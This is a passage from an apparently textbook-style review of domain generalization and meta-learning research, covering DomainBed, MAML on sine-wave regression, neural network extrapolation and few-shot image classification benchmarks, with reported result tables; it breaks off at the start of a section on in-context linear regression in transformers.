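By 2020 there were dozens of methods for this problem, and their developers had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test, DomainBed, and ran nine methods on seven datasets, including Coloured MNIST and PACS. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random choices of settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

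A setting such as λ in IRM is hard to choose without examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared several ways of choosing, including by accuracy on held-back pictures from the training domains and by accuracy on pictures from the test domain. They do not consider choosing with test pictures valid, but it gives an idea of how much room there is for improvement. The table gives accuracies in per cent for ERM and three other methods, including CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across domains.

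| Method | Coloured MNIST, settings chosen on test domain | Coloured MNIST, settings chosen on training domains | PACS, settings chosen on training domains | Average of seven datasets, settings chosen on training domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5 | 52.0 | 85.7 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 70.2 | 51.8 | 84.4 | 66.0 |
| MLDG | 58.4 | 51.6 | 84.8 | 66.8 |
| CORAL | 57.6 | 51.7 | 86.0 | 67.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Their Coloured MNIST figures are averages over three choices of held-out set. In two of these, the reversed set is used for training, so colour matches the label only about half the time in the training data and ERM can learn shape. The third choice holds out the reversed set, as in the original problem, and ERM fails on it.

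IRM had a clear advantage on Coloured MNIST only when the settings were chosen by accuracy on test pictures. The colour rule also works on held-back training pictures, so choosing λ by accuracy on them favours values at which the penalty has little effect. MLDG gained nothing with either method of choosing settings, as expected from the arithmetic above.

Improvements to ordinary training raised accuracy far more than the choice of method did. ERM scored 85.7% on PACS, above the best published result of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, random alterations to the training images and careful tuning were responsible. Three years earlier, the pooled baseline of Li and colleagues had scored 67.2% with an older network, so ERM had gained about 18 points, while MLDG had added three. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not claim to have refuted the earlier work, since competing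 methods might also improve with the same techniques.

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports their result, with small exceptions. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent evaluation. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method beat ERM by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets when only the last part of the network was trained. When the whole network was trained and PACS photographs were held out, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest PACS style, though, so there was little room for any method to improve on ERM.

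Some newer methods score higher than ERM. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM, 85.5% for Fishr and 86.4% for SAGM. But ERM scored almost two points higher in the 2020 results, and SAGM's lead over that score is smaller than its margin of error. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) tested methods that, like MLDG, look for training steps on which the domains agree. Several beat ERM on datasets of real pictures, but their settings were chosen using test-domain data, and the paper's own method gave no significant gain on the synthetic digits.

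Model selection remains unsolved. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) studies how to choose among the 51 versions of a network saved during each of 540 training runs. Beating ERM on Coloured MNIST is also still an open problem, and *FML-bench* (2026) sets it as a task for AI research agents.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted that all of the field's datasets are realistic, since the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a few. On Coloured MNIST too, five labelled test pictures would almost always expose the colour rule, which has less than a 1% chance of getting three or more of them right.

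## Sine waves: one fixed function against a network trained to adapt

On Coloured MNIST, classifying by shape would have worked on every set of pictures, and the difficulty was getting training to select that rule. In fitting sine waves, no single fixed rule works for every wave. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) used this problem to introduce MAML, a gradient-based meta-learner, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Each task is one wave, y = A sin(x + p), with an amplitude A between 0.1 and 5 and a phase p between 0 and π. The learner gets a few points on the wave, with x between −5 and 5, and has to predict the rest. Error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the wave.

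### The best single function

Suppose someone trains an ordinary network on points from all the waves pooled together. Its only input is x, so it gives one answer at each x, whichever wave the point came from. To find the best answer, it helps to rewrite the wave:

$$A \sin(x+p) = a \sin x + b \cos x, \qquad a = A\cos p, \quad b = A \sin p$$

Every wave is a mixture of the same two curves, and two numbers, a and b, settle which wave it is. Squared error is lowest when the prediction at each x equals the average of the correct values there, so the best fixed function is the average wave. If A and p are uniformly distributed, A averages 2.55. For phases from 0 to π, cos p averages zero and sin p averages 2/π. So a averages zero, b averages 2.55 × 2/π, and

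$$f^*(x) = 2.55 \times \frac{2}{\pi} \cos x \approx 1.62 \cos x$$

At x = 0 the waves have values anywhere from 0 to 5, and the best fixed function outputs 1.62 for all of them. A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of about 4.25, the mean square of the waves. The average wave has a mean square of about 1.25 over this range of x, so predicting it lowers the error to 4.25 − 1.25 = 3.0. A larger network or more training data cannot lower the error further. The best fixed function is wrong for nearly every wave because its input doesn't indicate which wave to predict.

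One remedy is to add that information to the input. Vettoruzzo and colleagues describe networks that receive a task descriptor, which can be as simple as an index number, alongside the ordinary input. Finn and colleagues gave such a network the true amplitude and phase to establish an upper bound on performance. But a learner given a new wave has only a few points from it and no descriptor.

### Fine-tuning the pooled network

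The pooled network could still adapt by fine-tuning, and five points on a new wave are plenty in principle, since a and b are the only unknowns. To test this, Finn and colleagues pre-trained a network on the pooled waves and fine-tuned it on five points from a new wave with an automatically tuned step size. They compared it with MAML, which fine-tunes in the same way from a different starting point.

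They also tried averaging weights instead of outputs. They trained 500 separate networks, each on its own wave until its error was below 0.02, then averaged their weights and fine-tuned from that average. The table gives the mean squared error on new waves and includes only the best of three versions of the averaging method.

| Starting point for fine-tuning on five points | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
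|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights of 500 single-wave networks | 2.91 | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| One network trained on all waves | 2.41 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| MAML | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Fine-tuning helps the pooled network, whose expected error beforehand is at least 3.0, but after ten steps its error is still more than six times MAML's. Finn and colleagues attribute this to the contradictory answers in the pooled data, from which the network may learn little beyond the range of the outputs. MAML's error was also much lower when both networks were fine-tuned on 10 or 20 points.

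This is a fair control in that both networks trained on the same waves and were fine-tuned on the same points, but the problem is an unusually bad one for pooled training. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) uses a version with phases from 0 to 2π, where the average wave is zero everywhere, and presents it as a case designed so that pooled training cannot produce a useful starting point. With photographs, by contrast, a network trained on many categories together learns features that help with other categories. The test waves in the table came from the same ranges as the training waves, so these results show that meta-learning helps with unseen draws from a known distribution, but they don't show whether it helps on out-of-distribution tasks.

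### How MAML chooses a starting point

MAML learns only the starting weights θ and leaves the network's design and update rule unchanged. The inner loop takes one gradient step on a wave's support set S, which gives adapted weights θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, S). The outer loop measures the loss of θ′ on the wave's query set Q and updates θ, not θ′, to lower the sum of the query losses over a batch of waves.

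In the sine experiment the network had two hidden layers of 40 units, each support set had 10 points and the inner step size α was 0.01. The unusual part is the outer update, because the loss depends on θ′ while the update applies to θ. By the chain rule, the gradient for one wave is

$$\nabla_{\theta}\, L(\theta', Q) = \big(I - \alpha H_S(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L(\theta', Q)$$

where the gradient on the right is taken at θ′, I is the identity matrix, and H_S(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. The factor in brackets expresses how a small change in θ changes θ′. A change in the start moves the adapted weights directly, and it also alters the gradient that the inner step follows. First-order MAML drops the second effect by setting H_S to zero. Finn and colleagues found that this worked almost as well on a benchmark of small photographs and made the network's computations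 about a third faster.

Nichol and colleagues explain what MAML favours with the same kind of small-step approximation used for MLDG, which simulates a change of domain. The objective is again roughly the pooled loss plus a term that rewards agreement between two gradients, but here both gradients come from the same task. MAML therefore favours weights at which a step that reduces the error on some points of a wave also reduces it on the wave's other points.

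Nichol and colleagues tested MAML and a simpler relative of theirs, Reptile, on the waves with phases from 0 to 2π. Reptile trains on one task for several steps and then moves its starting weights part of the way towards the weights it reached. Before adapting, both networks output roughly zero for every x, as a pooled network would. After 32 gradient steps on ten points, they closely matched the new wave. They therefore differed from the pooled network in the internal features from which they computed their output. Finn and colleagues likewise suggest that MAML finds features that suit many tasks and need only slight changes, which on images are mostly to the last layer.

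### An example with one weight

The smallest case in which a gradient-based learner can leave its training distribution has a single weight w. The tasks are lines through the origin, y = sx, the model is y = wx, and the training slopes s are 1 and 3. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, we can take the loss as ½(w − s)², whose gradient is w − s. With a step size of ½, the adapted weight is

$$w' = w - \tfrac{1}{2}(w - s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + s)$$

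so each step halves the distance to the true slope. MAML's outer gradient for one task is (1 − ½)(w′ − s), or ¼(w − s). Over the two training slopes these gradients cancel at w = 2, which is the learned start.

Now suppose a new line has slope 11. Three gradient steps take the weight from 2 to 6.5, 8.75 and then 9.875. The learner can approach a slope far outside its training range because the gradient is computed from the new data. A learner that can only choose among the training slopes (in Bayesian terms, one whose prior rules out all others) stops at 3, however many points it gets.

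The learned start contributes very little to this success. Pooled training on slopes 1 and 3 would also end at w = 2, and fine-tuning would then reach 11 as before. A learner that takes no gradient steps could also succeed by dividing y by x, which gives 11 immediately. Both this learner and one that picks the nearer of 1 and 3 would score perfectly on the training slopes, so those slopes do not determine which learner training produces.

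Gradient steps also need a suitable size. If the inputs on the new line were twice as large, the loss would be 2(w − s)² and its gradient 4(w − s). A step of size ½ would then take the weight from 2 to 20, and the next would take it back to 2, so it would never get closer to 11. With still larger inputs, the weight would move further from 11 with each step.

MAML's starting weight differs from the pooled one when some tasks' optima are harder to reach than others. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, built such a case, also with one weight. The first task has the loss 1.3(w − 5)². The second has its optimum at 100, but its loss is nearly flat below w = 50. Pooled training ended near the first optimum because the first task's gradients are much larger, and fine-tuning from there failed on the second task. With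 25 inner steps, MAML found a start at about 85 and could reach both optima from there. With only five, the result depended on the random initial weight, because five steps were not always enough to cross the flat stretch.

A start of 85 is a poor answer to the first task before adaptation, but MAML allows it because the method counts only the loss after adaptation. Huisman and colleagues argue that this can become a handicap when the new task is very different from the training tasks. A pooled network at least has features that were useful without adaptation, while MAML's start is specialised for quick adaptation to tasks from its training distribution.

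### Gradient steps against black-box learners

Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that adapting only by gradient steps does not make a meta-learner less expressive than a black-box learner, which can in principle compute any function of the support set. For any continuous rule that predicts from a support set and a new input, and that ignores the order of the examples, there is a deep enough network whose predictions after one gradient step approximate the rule as closely as desired.

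The proof needs depth because one step on one example can change each weight matrix only by a matrix of rank one, whereas the product of many matrices can change much more. It also needs a loss whose gradient reveals the label. Squared error and the usual classification loss qualify, but absolute error does not, because its gradient shows only whether the prediction was too high or too low. In an experiment on cubic polynomials, Finn and Levine varied the depth from one to five hidden layers while keeping the number of weights at about 40,000. MAML improved with depth, while a network that received the polynomial's coefficients as input needed only one hidden layer.

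The theorem shows what a network could do with suitable weights, but training may not find them. It also means that sensible behaviour on new tasks isn't guaranteed, because a network that can imitate any learning rule with one gradient step can imitate the one that stops at slope 3. Finn and Levine's construction works even when the gradient points in an unhelpful direction. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether MAML copes better with out-of-distribution tasks than black-box learners.

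Finn and Levine compared MAML with two leading meta-learning methods of the time, SNAIL, which processes the examples as a sequence with convolution and attention layers, and MetaNet. All three trained on the usual waves with five points each and did about equally well on new waves from the training ranges. The out-of-distribution tests used amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from π to 2π. A second set of tests used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with the test characters stretched or slanted. MAML did better outside the training distribution on both sets of tests, and its lead grew as the tasks moved further from that distribution.

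MAML had trained with five inner gradient steps, but taking more steps on the sine waves also lowered its error, especially out of distribution. A network trained without MAML, and with the amplitude and phase as extra inputs, easily overfitted when fine-tuned on out-of-distribution waves. This control separates the effect of MAML from that of fine-tuning in general, but it is not the same as the pooled network.

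The test tasks were outside the range of the training distribution, but they had the same structure. A phase between π and 2π turns a training wave upside down. The fixed function 1.62 cos x does badly on these flipped waves, with an expected error of about 8.0, nearly twice that of always answering zero. But the flipped waves are still mixtures of sin x and cos x with different values of a and b, and so are waves with larger amplitudes. A learner whose features include something like these two curves only has to find two numbers, much as the one-weight learner had to find a slope.

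### Larger amplitudes and new frequencies

Waves with another frequency, such as sin 2x, are not mixtures of sin x and cos x, so they test whether adaptation still works when the structure changes. *Model of Models* (2026) reports experiments on both kinds of change. In its method, which is closely related to the black-box learners, one network takes the support examples as input and directly outputs a small specialist model for the task. On waves from the training ranges, the method's error was 30 to 400 times lower than MAML's.

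When the amplitude rose beyond 5, the new method's error grew about tenfold from each band of amplitudes to the next but stayed 30 to 250 times lower than MAML's. MAML's inner loop diverged at the largest amplitudes. Large errors produced large gradients, which led to even larger errors because the step size was fixed, and after 20 steps the result was no longer a valid number. On new frequencies both methods failed, though MAML's performance worsened about half as much as the new method's.

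One reason Nichol and colleagues give for preferring learners like MAML to networks that read in the examples is that such learners fall back on a sensible learning algorithm out of distribution, and so do better there. These results weaken that general claim. The fallback is sensible only if the steps are the right size for the new task. A smaller or adjustable step size might have prevented the divergence, so the comparison does not show that gradient steps are unsuited to large amplitudes. But the method without gradient steps extrapolated better here, and neither method passed the one test in which MAML was more robust.

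Most work on the benchmark tests only within the training ranges. *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (2025), for instance, keeps the original amplitude and phase ranges and tests on 1,000 new waves.

*Model-Agnostic Learning to Meta-Learn* (Devos and Dandi, 2020) proposes letting the starting point adapt as well. Devos and Dandi observe that a meta-learned ability to adapt does not carry over well to related but different task distributions. They group the waves into families, where waves in the same family share a phase but differ in amplitude. At test time, the learner first updates its starting point using a few data points from each of five waves in a new family. It then adapts to the target wave as MAML does. Training rewards good results after both stages, which adds a third level to the two in ordinary meta-learning.

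In a preliminary experiment, this method fitted the target waves better than MAML, which gained less from updating its starting weights on the five related waves. But the phases of the training and test families came from the same range, 0 to π. The method therefore still assumes that training and test share a distribution, though now of task families rather than individual tasks. It also needs several tasks from the new family, which someone facing a single new task does not have.

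### Inputs outside the training range

All these experiments varied the wave but kept x between −5 and 5. Finn and colleagues found that MAML could complete a wave even when all the given points lay in one half of that range, and concluded that it had learned that sine waves are periodic. But the network had already trained on other waves across the whole range, which covers only about one and a half periods. It could have completed the wave by learning the shape of the curves between −5 and 5, without learning that they repeat.

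Outside that range, the network's design prevents it from following a sine wave indefinitely. Its units are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The network's output is therefore made of a finite number of straight pieces, and beyond the last bend it is a single straight line. Gradient steps can move the bends, but the output beyond the last one is still a straight line.

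Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of ReLU networks become nearly linear soon after leaving the training range. They trained networks on several curved functions and examined the predictions outside the training data, along directions leading away from the origin. A straight line always accounted for more than 99% of the variation, so the networks failed to extrapolate cosines, squares and square roots. The paper also proves that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches a constant, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t.

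The networks did extrapolate linear functions, provided that the training data covered every direction from the origin. When one input was always positive in training, or never varied, the error was much larger. Xu and colleagues also found that extrapolation improved when the network's units resembled the target. Units based on the tanh function extrapolated tanh well if the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other functions well. Networks that operate on graphs can handle larger graphs than they were trained on, in problems such as finding shortest paths, if their design already contains the non-linear step the problem requires. In these cases the designer supplies the knowledge that makes extrapolation possible.

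*Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) describes a learner whose parameters are a text that a language model interprets and revises during training. The paper reports that GPT-4o, given noisy points on a sine wave for x between −3 and 3 and only a definition of the problem, ended up with a straight line. When the starting text added that the data looked periodic, the learner found a very good approximation and extrapolated much better than a neural network. The same hint helped less with Llama-3, a weaker model.

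Networks often behave differently on unfamiliar images and text, which have thousands of input values instead of one. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found on eight datasets that predictions drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the best answer the network could give without looking at the input. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the terms that do not depend on the input dominate the output. This need not contradict the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found. Those lines appear as the inputs grow ever larger, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images through noise, rotation or a different style.

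This tendency can reduce the harm from mistakes. In one test by Kang and colleagues, a network sorts small photographs into ten classes and earns 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A random guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so declining is better than guessing. As they added noise to the pictures, a network trained to predict these rewards declined more and more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never declined. They also found exceptions to the tendency, such as images altered deliberately to mislead the network.

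## Recognising new kinds of object from a few pictures

In the sine-wave tests, an ordinary network trained on all the waves together was a poor starting point for learning a new one. The same control was much stronger with photographs. The usual test there is few-shot classification, in which a model sees a few labelled pictures of unfamiliar categories and then has to recognise other pictures of them.

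The best-known benchmark, miniImageNet, has 100 ImageNet categories with 600 pictures each, reduced to 84 × 84 pixels. Researchers train on 64 of the categories, use 16 to choose between versions of the model, and test on the other 20. For each test task, they pick five of the 20 categories at random and give the model a support set with one or five pictures of each. The model then sorts a query set of other pictures into the five categories. Random guessing would score 20%. The reported accuracy is an average over hundreds or thousands of such tasks.

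### Prototypical networks

One of the simplest metric-based meta-learners comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. A network f converts each picture x into a list of numbers, called features. The prototype of category k is the average of the features of its support pictures S_k, and the model compares each query picture with every prototype:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i), \qquad p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|f(x)-c_k\|^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\|f(x)-c_j\|^2\right)}$$

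Suppose there are two features and two support pictures per category. If the cats are at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and the dogs at (5, 0) and (7, 0), the prototypes are (1, 0) and (6, 0). A query picture at (3, 0) has squared distances of 4 and 9 from them, so the model gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%, of being a cat.

Training draws tasks from the 64 training categories and adjusts f to raise the probability of the correct answers on the query pictures. On a new task, the weights stay fixed and the model only averages the support features. Prototypical networks reached 49.4% accuracy on miniImageNet with one picture per category and 68.2% with five. A control that gave each query picture the category of its nearest support picture, using the features of an ordinary classifier, reached 28.9% and 49.8%.

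That control was weak, as later work showed, and a little algebra suggests a better one. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$-\|f(x)-c_k\|^2 = 2\,c_k \cdot f(x) - \|c_k\|^2 - \|f(x)\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every category, so it doesn't affect the answer. A prototypical network is therefore a fixed set of features with a linear final layer, whose weights 2c_k come directly from the support pictures. Replacing an ordinary network's final layer with one trained on the support set can give it the same form. The two approaches differ only in how they train the features and find the final layer's weights.

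### Why new categories are already a shift

Setlur and colleagues argue that the miniImageNet test is out-of-distribution, even though the categories are split at random, because the random draw should be of tasks, each a choice of five categories. Suppose that training and test tasks both came from one source that picks five of the same 100 categories at random. A training task would have about a 32% chance of containing none of the 20 test categories, and ten tasks in a row would have about a 1 in 90,000 chance of avoiding them. Meta-training normally uses thousands of tasks, none of which contains a test category. If the source had a far larger pool of categories, training tasks could easily avoid those 20, but thousands of them would cover far more than miniImageNet's 64 training categories.

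Every test task on miniImageNet is therefore outside the range of the training tasks. The shift is fairly small, since all the pictures come from ImageNet, but it is enough to change which method looks best. Setlur and colleagues compared prototypical networks, first-order MAML and two methods that fit a linear classifier to each support set. One of these two fits the classifier by ridge regression and the other as a support vector machine (SVM), and both train the features to suit the classifier.

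The tests used FEMNIST, where each task is to recognise one person's handwritten characters from a single example of each. The test writers are new but come from the same random split as the training writers. The tests also used the shoe photographs described earlier, both with attribute pairs from the training source and with attributes that never appeared in training. Accuracies are in per cent.

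| Method | FEMNIST (in-distribution) | Shoes (in-distribution) | Shoes, new attributes (OOD) | miniImageNet, five pictures (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.72 | 86.58 | 74.67 | 76.22 |
| Ridge regression | 94.71 | 85.56 | 73.50 | 77.20 |
| SVM | 94.22 | 85.12 | 72.84 | 77.72 |
| First-order MAML | not applicable | 80.14 | 68.12 | 75.96 |

Prototypical networks came first on both in-distribution tests, though they were effectively tied with ridge regression on FEMNIST. They came third on miniImageNet but first on the shoes with new attributes, so a change of distribution does not always favour the SVM. A ranking from miniImageNet alone does not show which method is best within a distribution or on another kind of shift.

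Even on miniImageNet, the ranking depends partly on which 20 categories are in the test. Setlur and colleagues took two trained models whose accuracies differed by half a point over 552 ImageNet categories and compared them repeatedly on random sets of 20 of those categories. The worse model scored higher in 20% of the comparisons. This never happened with sets of 160 categories. The gap between ridge regression and the SVM in the table is also about half a point.

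### An ordinary network with a new final layer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, compared four meta-learners with an ordinary baseline under the same conditions. For the baseline, they trained a network to classify all the training categories, froze every layer but the last, then replaced that layer and trained the new one on the support pictures. This is a restricted form of fine-tuning.

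Earlier comparisons underestimated this baseline because they trained it without altered copies of the pictures. With a small four-layer network, adding random crops, mirror images and colour changes raised its accuracy on miniImageNet from 54.5% to 62.5% when it was given five pictures of each new kind of object. Prototypical networks scored 64.2% and MAML 62.7% with the same network and alterations.

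Chen and colleagues then used a deeper network, ResNet-18, and CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They trained the models either on some of these species or on miniImageNet, then tested them on unseen bird species. The table gives accuracies in per cent with five pictures per category.

| Method | Train and test on miniImageNet | Train and test on birds | Train on miniImageNet, test on birds |
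|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, new final layer | 74.27 | 82.85 | 65.57 |
| Prototypical networks | 73.68 | 86.64 | 62.02 |
| Matching networks | 68.88 | 84.45 | 53.07 |
| First-order MAML | 65.72 | 83.47 | 51.34 |

Matching networks, an older relative of prototypical networks, compare a query with each support picture instead of with an average. All three meta-learners beat the ordinary network when the training and test pictures were both of birds, but did worse than it when the training pictures were of everyday objects instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that meta-training did not prepare the models for this change, because its support sets all came from a single dataset.

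Too little adaptation at test time also seems to explain part of the loss. When Chen and colleagues gave MAML 100 gradient steps on the support set, and gave matching networks a newly trained final layer, both improved significantly, especially when they were trained on miniImageNet and tested on the birds. A newly trained final layer could make prototypical networks worse when the new categories were similar to the old ones.

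Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, found much the same with a different network and simpler adaptation. They trained a ResNet-12 on the 64 categories at once, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to its features on each support set. With five pictures per category, this method scored 79.6% on miniImageNet, against 78.6% for an SVM-based meta-learner with the same type of network. With one picture, it scored 62.0% against 62.6%. Training a second copy of the network to match both the labels and the first copy's output probabilities raised the scores to 82.1% with five pictures and 64.8% with one.

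Most of the accuracy in these experiments came from the features. Fine-tuning a whole network on one picture per category gave 57.7% in earlier work, while Tian and colleagues obtained 61.1% by freezing a network of the same design and fitting only the linear classifier. Features learned without labels were almost as accurate as those learned with them. With a ResNet-50 and five pictures per category, features learned from the training pictures gave 73.0% without labels and 73.8% with labels.

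Pooling all the training data into one problem worked here but failed on the sine waves. Tian and colleagues give the likely reason, which is that the categories in these benchmarks are mutually exclusive, so all the five-way tasks fit into a single 64-way task without conflict, whereas the pooled sine waves contradicted one another. Telling 64 categories apart at once is also harder than telling five apart, which may force the network to learn more detailed features. When Tian and colleagues gave the network a separate final layer for each task instead of merging the tasks, one-picture accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.5%.

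### What MAML changes when it adapts

Later experiments supported Finn and colleagues' suggestion that, on images, MAML adapts mostly in the final layer. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained a four-layer network with MAML, then froze some of its layers during adaptation to the test tasks. When only the final layer could adapt, accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 63.1% to 61.0% with five pictures per class, and from 46.9% to 46.3% with one. The features before and after adaptation were also nearly identical, as measured by their correlation.

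ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop) removes MAML's inner loop for everything except the final layer during training as well. It scored 61.5% and 46.7%, and adapted about four times as fast. A further version discards the final layer at test time and labels each query picture by its similarity to the support pictures, with no gradient steps. It scored 62.2% and 48.0%. MAML thus succeeded on miniImageNet mostly by reusing good features on every task, much as the ordinary baseline does.

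The way MAML obtained those features may still matter. Raghu and colleagues compared several ways of training the same small network, each time using the similarity method on the test tasks:

| Training | One picture per category | Five pictures per category |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary classification of all training categories | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| None (random weights) | 32.9% | 43.2% |

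The similarity method probably accounts for much of the difference between these results and those of Chen and colleagues, whose ordinary baseline equalled MAML with a small network and five pictures. When they replaced the baseline's newly trained final layer with a search for the most similar support picture, its five-picture accuracy fell from 62.5% to 56.7%, close to the 54.4% in the table. With one picture, the search did slightly better than the new layer, so the similarity method does not explain the gap there. Meta-training appears to produce features that work well with simple comparisons, while ordinary features need a classifier fitted to them.

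### Crops, satellites, skin and X-rays

Birds and everyday objects both appear in ordinary photographs. In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Guo and colleagues (2020) still trained on miniImageNet but tested on four sets of images that differ from it much more. Pictures of diseased crop leaves are natural photographs of a specialised subject. Satellite pictures are in colour but have no perspective. Close-ups of skin lesions don't show natural scenes, and chest X-rays are the least like photographs.

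Simple fine-tuning beat every meta-learning method by 12.8% in average accuracy. Recent meta-learners did worse than older ones, and in some cases meta-learning did worse than a network with random weights, which means that training on everyday photographs had lowered accuracy. All the methods tended to be less accurate on pictures that were less like natural photographs.

*Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning*, a later paper described further below, gives an idea of how steep this fall is. With five pictures per category, a single model was 96.1% accurate on crop diseases, 87.1% on satellite pictures, 53.0% on skin lesions and 26.8% on X-rays. Guessing would give 20%, so five X-rays of each condition taught the model very little.

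*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten existing image collections, including handwritten characters, aircraft, fungi and sketches. It reserves two of them, traffic signs and a set of everyday scenes called MSCOCO, entirely for testing. Its tasks are also less uniform than those of miniImageNet, with between five and 50 categories each and many more support pictures for some categories than for others. The paper's own method, Proto-MAML, sets the final layer to the prototypical network's weights and then adapts the whole network by gradient steps. It beat first-order MAML by a large margin.

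Tian and colleagues tested their frozen network on this benchmark after training it only on *Meta-Dataset*'s ImageNet categories. For each of the ten collections, they compared it with the best result that Triantafillou and colleagues got from seven methods and several network designs. The frozen network scored higher on nine, averaging 68.0% against 60.9%. It scored 77.5% against 66.8% on traffic signs, but only 63.1% against 68.7% on aircraft. The seven methods included two ordinarily trained baselines, so part of the lead must come from details of the training rather than from the absence of meta-learning.

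### Large pretrained vision models

The comparisons above are informative because both sides trained on similar pictures. Large vision models do not meet this condition. *Florence* (2021) describes a model pretrained on a very large collection of images and text, without a meta-learning objective. Its developers adapted it to Guo and colleagues' test sets by ordinary gradient descent. With at least 20 pictures per category, it scored 99.6% on crop diseases, 97.1% on satellite pictures, 78.3% on skin lesions and 42.8% on chest X-rays.

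These scores help a practitioner decide what to try first, but they do not show whether ordinary pretraining is a better method than meta-learning, because miniImageNet has only 38,400 training pictures. It is also unclear how far the test sets lie outside the distribution of a model trained on web pictures, which include satellite images and medical scans. The experiments on CLIP and drawings showed how much such overlap can matter. But chest X-rays were still difficult for *Florence*, even with more labelled examples than most few-shot tests allow.

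Researchers still use the older set-up. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) takes its training pictures from miniImageNet and tests on the same four distant datasets. *Florence* dates from 2021, so vision models from 2026 may score higher.

### The case for meta-learning

Ordinary training did not beat meta-learning on every test. Setlur and colleagues found about 700 unused ImageNet pictures for each of miniImageNet's training categories and tested models on tasks made from these. The tasks were in-distribution because they used new pictures of the training categories. Two methods based on ordinary pretraining, which had beaten all the meta-learners on new categories, could not beat the best meta-learners here. Meta-learning thus had the advantage on familiar kinds of task but not on unfamiliar ones, which is nearly the opposite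 of what Peng's claim suggests.

Meta-learners also did better in several tests with a single picture per category. When Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on birds and tested it on unseen species, matching networks scored 73.5% and prototypical networks 73.0%, compared with 65.5% for the ordinary baseline. Meta-learners sometimes kept their advantage on a different dataset. After training on handwritten characters from non-Latin alphabets, the four meta-learners recognised English letters and digits with 70% to 76% accuracy from one example each, compared with 64% for the baseline. With five examples, the gap nearly disappeared. Chen and colleagues suspect that the baseline had overfitted the training characters because this test did not use altered copies of the pictures.

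Meta-learning and fine-tuning can also be combined. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) builds fine-tuning into the meta-training and adds altered copies of the support pictures. Its final model averaged 73.8% on Guo and colleagues' four test sets, compared with 67.3% for the earlier fine-tuned baseline. The lead was largest with five pictures per category, where the paper attributes it mostly to the altered copies, so the gain does not measure the value of meta-training alone.

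Another reply is that meta-learners should learn to change their features instead of reusing them. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a variant of MAML whose inner loop updates the feature layers and leaves the final layer fixed, the reverse of ANIL. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test pictures came from a different dataset. Reusing features may therefore be enough on miniImageNet but a handicap on pictures less like the training data. Raghu and colleagues had noted that they mainly studied standard benchmarks and that methods that learn more at test time might suit other problems.

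Tian and colleagues expect that methods such as MAML may still be preferable in areas such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Their merged training also depends on the tasks not conflicting. In Setlur and colleagues' shoe tests, each task represents one shopper's taste, and the same shoe can be a correct answer for one shopper and a wrong one for another, so merging the tasks would create contradictions like those in the sine wave tasks.

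## Linear regression inside a transformer: how varied the training tasks must be

When tasks contradict one another, as the sine waves did, a network that sees only x has to get some of them wrong. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can take the examples of a task as part of its input, because its attention layers let the answer at one position draw on everything earlier in the sequence. Linear regression is a common test of how well this works. Each task is a hidden rule, a list of d numbers w, and the network reads a sequence

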